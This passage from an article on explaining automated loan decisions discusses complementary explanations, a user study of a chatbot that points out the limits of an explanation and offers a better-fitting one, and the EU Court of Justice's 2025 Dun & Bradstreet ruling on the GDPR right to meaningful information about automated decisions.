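More information did not reliably correct the mistakes. When participants saw all three explanations on one screen, they often stayed with a favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed. They then questioned a chatbot that replied with whichever explanation suited the question, but many misunderstandings persisted because the chatbot never told them why the original explanation couldn't support their conclusion. Similarly, being able to open the full tree with one click may not help an applicant much if they have already misread the path.

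### Pairing explanations

An earlier proposal was to choose a second explanation that supplies what readers would otherwise be likely to guess wrongly. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, call this a complementary explanation. They note that a surrogate tree does not show its fidelity or the relationships between features.

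They measure what explanation *Y* adds to explanation *X* as

$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

Here *H(Y)* is the amount of intelligible information in *Y*, and *I(X;Y)* is the amount that both explanations share. If *Y* contains eight facts and two also appear in *X*, the gain is six. Some overlap is useful because readers need a way to connect the two explanations. A breakdown of one person's score fits well with a list of changes that would alter that score, while a ranking of features across all applicants has too little in common with the list. The formula works better as a checklist than as a measurement, since there is no standard way to count the information in a chart.

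Xuan and colleagues advise against pairing decision rules with counterfactuals, because both describe which feature values determine the output. With a surrogate, the two overlap in this way only if the counterfactuals come from the tree. A change that the bank has run through the network itself shows whether the tree's advice works. The loan tree would also pair well with a chart showing that the three conditions count equally, which would correct the false impression that income matters most.

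The 2025 paper describes a framework and leaves user testing for later. A test a year later combined part of the idea with conversation.

### Correcting misreadings through conversation

After the interviews, Xuan and colleagues built a new chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It handles a question in four steps:

1. Work out what the person wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can answer that.
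3. If it can't, explain why not.
4. Show a different explanation that can, and say why it fits the question.

A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, using prepared notes on each explanation's purpose, workings and limits. Ordinary programs calculate the explanations, which reduces the risk that the language model will invent them.

The researchers tested it online with 316 people. About half saw each feature's contribution to a score, and the rest saw the curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a brief note on its meaning, a second also had a chatbot that stopped after the third step, and a third had the full chatbot. The chatbot users asked at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The correct answer to six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

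The table shows accuracy for people who saw feature contributions. The middle row follows from the other two, because six of the ten questions had no answer in the explanation.

| Questions | Explanation alone | Chatbot explains limits | Chatbot also shows another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the explanation | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Not answerable | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| All ten | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |

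Without help, people failed to recognise most of the questions that the explanation could not answer. For the curves, accuracy on all ten questions was 40.1% without help, 49.2% when people were told about the explanation's limits, and 72.0% when they were also given a proper answer.

Scores rose on both the answerable and the unanswerable questions. Just choosing "cannot tell" more often could have raised scores on the unanswerable questions, but it would have lowered them on the answerable ones. The difference in time is a more serious concern. The groups with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study and the group without one spent ten, so some of the improvement may come from longer practice. Longer practice can't explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, which took almost equally long.

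The test came straight after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. It also didn't include surrogate trees or a well-written printed warning, which would be much cheaper than a chatbot. Xuan and colleagues warn against listing every limit at once, because readers would have to work out which ones matter to them. Anik and Bunt suggest a short label that states what an explanation is for and what it can't establish. On a loan path, the label could read: "The order of these questions does not show which one mattered most. See the chart below for that." This explains the limit and points to the answer, as the more successful chatbot did. Its effect on readers would still need to be tested.

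### What EU law asks for

In the European Union, the amount of detail is also a legal question. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 before the EU Court of Justice, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, and an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet did not provide enough information.

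The dispute then turned to what information would be enough. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to hand over the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule over a year, so that the customer could check whether this information was accurate.

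The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the decision meets this standard on its own. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

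This favours a layered explanation. A full tree with hundreds of leaves would probably fail as the only explanation, for the same reason that a description of every step would. A short path through the tree, along with the changes that would have reversed the decision, is much closer to what the Court described.

However, the Court did not consider surrogates, and the words "actually applied" could be a problem for them, because a tree with high fidelity may still reach its outputs in a different way from the network. An organisation that relies on a tree would be in a stronger position if it had confirmed each stated reason on the network, for example by changing the applicant's debt and running the network again.

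The case also shows the danger of an explanation that contradicts the decision. The Austrian court noted signs that the information given to the customer was wrong. That information said she had very good credit, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A bank would make the same mistake if it sent a refused applicant a surrogate path that ended in "approve".

Companies can't avoid the duty by calling their methods trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A bank has reason to keep the full tree and its error report ready even if hardly any applicants open them, because a regulator may need that detail to check the short explanation.
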